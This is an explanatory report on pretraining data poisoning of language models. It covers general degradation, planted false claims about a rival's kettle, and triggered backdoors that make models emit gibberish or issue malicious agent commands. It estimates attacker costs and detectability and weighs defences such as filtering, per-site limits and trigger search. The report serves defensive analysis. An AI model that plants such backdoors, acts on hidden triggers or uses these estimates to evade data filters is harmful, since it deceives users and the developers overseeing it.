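Suppose an assistant answers 1 billion requests a day, and people ask about each subject as often as the corpus mentions it. A 5% error rate would make 50 million answers wrong. About 1,000 requests would concern the rival's kettle. If the model repeated the false claim in the same proportion as its training data, about 500 of those answers would include it.

The two attacks do similar amounts of harm per poisoned document. The general attack spoils one answer a day for every 10 documents, and the kettle attack spoils one for every 20. The advantage of a narrow target is that the attacker can choose the subject, at a total cost that a small group could afford.

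A given number of poisoned documents produces more false answers if people ask about a subject much more often than websites mention it. If one request in 10,000 were about a newly launched kettle, the same 10,000 documents would produce about 50,000 false answers a day.

Post-training would probably reduce these numbers. Instruction tuning left only 2 or 3 percentage points of the planted company preference in the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested.

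A backdoor doesn't affect a model's answers until the trigger appears in its input. An attacker who types the trigger disrupts only their own conversation. Anthropic suggests that someone could instead put the trigger on certain websites, so that a poisoned model produces gibberish when it retrieves their pages. This would affect everyone whose assistant uses that model and opens one of those pages.

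Ordinary users can also set off a backdoor if its trigger occurs in normal requests. The file-path trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* worked this way, and the largest model issued the malicious command in about half of single attempts. But the attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor did.

The harm from such a command depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent without permission to change files can't delete them. But if many organisations give the same model broad permissions, one trigger could cause damage in all of them at once.

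### How visible each attack is

Developers routinely measure a model's loss on clean text that it has not trained on. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* notes that when the damage is small, the rise in loss roughly equals the relative rise in perplexity. A 5% rise in perplexity therefore adds about 0.049 to the loss per token.

To notice that rise, a developer needs a clean model for comparison. Forecasting the loss from smaller models trained on the same corpus might not work, because the same share of poison would have damaged them too. A model trained on an older corpus would be a better reference.

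The narrow attack hardly changes the average loss. Even if the loss on every document about the kettle rose by 1, which would multiply perplexity on those documents by 2.7, the average over the whole corpus would rise by a millionth. A backdoor doesn't affect the result of this test unless the test text contains the trigger.

The same differences appear when someone inspects the data. If a fraction p of documents is poisoned, a random sample of about 3/p documents has a 95% chance of including at least one. (For general damage, where p is large, the exact figure is slightly lower.)

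| Goal | Rise in average loss | Random documents to inspect for a 95% chance of including one poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | 0.049, if perplexity rises by 5% | 62 |
| Narrow target | 0.000001, if loss on the attribute rises by 1 | 3 million |
| Backdoor | None without the trigger | 120 million |

The narrow attack is much easier to spot for someone who already suspects it. Anyone can ask the assistant about the kettle, and its manufacturer has a good reason to do so. A developer who searches the corpus for the kettle's name will find about 20,000 documents, half of them poisoned. But the developer can't do this for every subject.

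### Whether a larger corpus helps the attacker

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents they need stays nearly constant. The argument applies only to backdoors, since the other two goals require more poison as the clean data grows.

Even for backdoors, having more places to post poisoned text helps only an attacker who doesn't already have enough. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.8% of crawled pages have a comment form that anyone can use. That would be about 17 million pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. An attacker who can find such pages needs about 6,300 of them, and would still need that many if there were ten times as many to choose from.

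The inclusion probability matters more, and it depends on how the developer enlarges the corpus. If the developer loosens the filters so that twice as many pages pass, the attacker needs half as many pages. If the developer keeps the same filters and adds pages from new websites, the attacker needs about as many pages as before. A larger corpus does make random inspection harder, because finding 250 poisoned documents in ten times as much data takes a sample ten times as large.

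Anthropic also suggests that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because they were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text into a training set rather than by the exact number of documents. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

A longer page may be a poor substitute for many pages, though. Filters often remove documents of unusual length, and an attack that relies on a single page fails if that page is removed. If the model has to adjust towards the planted behaviour many times, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the number of separate documents could also matter.

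Attackers also can't test their text on the private pipelines used to train commercial models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* bases its inclusion estimate on one public pipeline and warns that commercial crawlers may differ in which pages they visit, how often they return and what they filter out.

Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools face a greater risk, because an attacker can study them in advance. Graf and colleagues expect models for languages with less online text to be at greater risk too, because an attacker could more easily supply a large share of that text.

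Anthropic calls the tested behaviours low-stakes and notes that earlier research found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

The evidence that a larger corpus makes a simple backdoor no harder to plant is much stronger than the evidence that it makes one easier to plant.

### Finding 250 documents among 10 billion

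One person inspecting a document a minute without a break would need about 228 years to get through the 120 million documents in the table. A developer would have to use automatic filters, which raise many false alarms when poison is this rare. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 44,000 would be poisoned.

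Nobody could review all of these, but the developer can discard them unread and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in every model Souly and colleagues trained. The attacker would then need 2,500 poisoned documents in the unfiltered corpus for 250 to remain after filtering. More generally, a filter that catches a share c of the poisoned documents multiplies the number the attacker needs by 1/(1 − c).

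Limiting the number of documents from any one website would also raise the attacker's costs. If the developer accepted at most ten per site, an attacker who used only their own websites would need 25 sites for the backdoor, 1,000 for the narrow target and about 48 million for general damage. The Pravda network has roughly 150 sites, so the limit would admit at most about 1,500 of its 40,000 items in Common Crawl. The limit would also remove most of the text from large, reliable sites unless the developer exempted them.

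This limit would do little against comments scattered across thousands of other people's websites. To counter these, Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. Such pages make up only about 0.8% of crawled pages, so a developer could even exclude them all and lose little text. The website software WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so making its default settings stricter could also protect many sites.

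After someone finds one poisoned document, records of where each document came from would let the developer check everything else from the same source and identify every model that trained on it. The records would not reveal that a new page is false.

Developers could also look for the trigger. They can't test every possible string, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 40 billion two-token strings and 8 quadrillion three-token strings. Matsuoka points out that a trigger could be a combination of topics, dates and available tools rather than a fixed string, and warns that tests in a chat window don't show that a model is safe to use as an agent.

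If a simple backdoor takes more than 100 documents with the same unusual string, the developer needs to test only the unusual strings that appear in that many training documents. This is an example of why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model.

Such a search can't find a trigger that is missing from the data. According to Souly and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) taught a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the corpus. Souly and colleagues did not test a search for triggers, and they leave detection to future work.

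### What official bodies recommend

The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and government cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and a permanent log of every change to a dataset. These measures don't help if a page was already poisoned when a crawler stored it, and the guidance calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor".

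For crawled data, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls only a few sites, but it is hard to apply to ordinary text because most legitimate pages are unique and deduplication removes copies. The NSA advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

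The guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison, so that the model forgets it. This should reduce general damage and weaken false claims about the kettle. But in fine-tuning experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, extra clean data did little against backdoors.

Other official publications cover specific defences in less detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed" and calls for more defensive research. According to Zhang and colleagues' security review, the International AI Safety Reports assess risks broadly but do not discuss technical countermeasures at length.

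### Known incidents

Planted text often fails to reach a corpus, and even if it does, later training can remove its effect. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies is more alarmed, arguing that an attacker may succeed just by placing corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, and that detection and defence remain weak.

INSS (2026) lists four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but none is a confirmed attack on the pretraining data of a deployed language model:

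- Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post offensive messages in 2016 because of what users sent it after its release.
- The Wikipedia and LAION attacks of 2023 were research by Carlini and colleagues, not attacks on anyone's model.
- The Pravda network is a real campaign, but the chatbot audits did not trace any false answer to training.
- The 2018 case was a research study that involved the blood-thinning drug warfarin.

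Matsuoka looked for attacks in which a dormant instruction spreads through many AI agents and a later trigger makes them cause destruction together. He found no public record of a complete case in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. That doesn't rule out simpler attacks on pretraining data.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against attacks that degrade a whole model than against backdoors. An attack that made a major model noticeably worse at everything would be hard to miss, but a backdoor could go unnoticed in a deployed model until its trigger appears.
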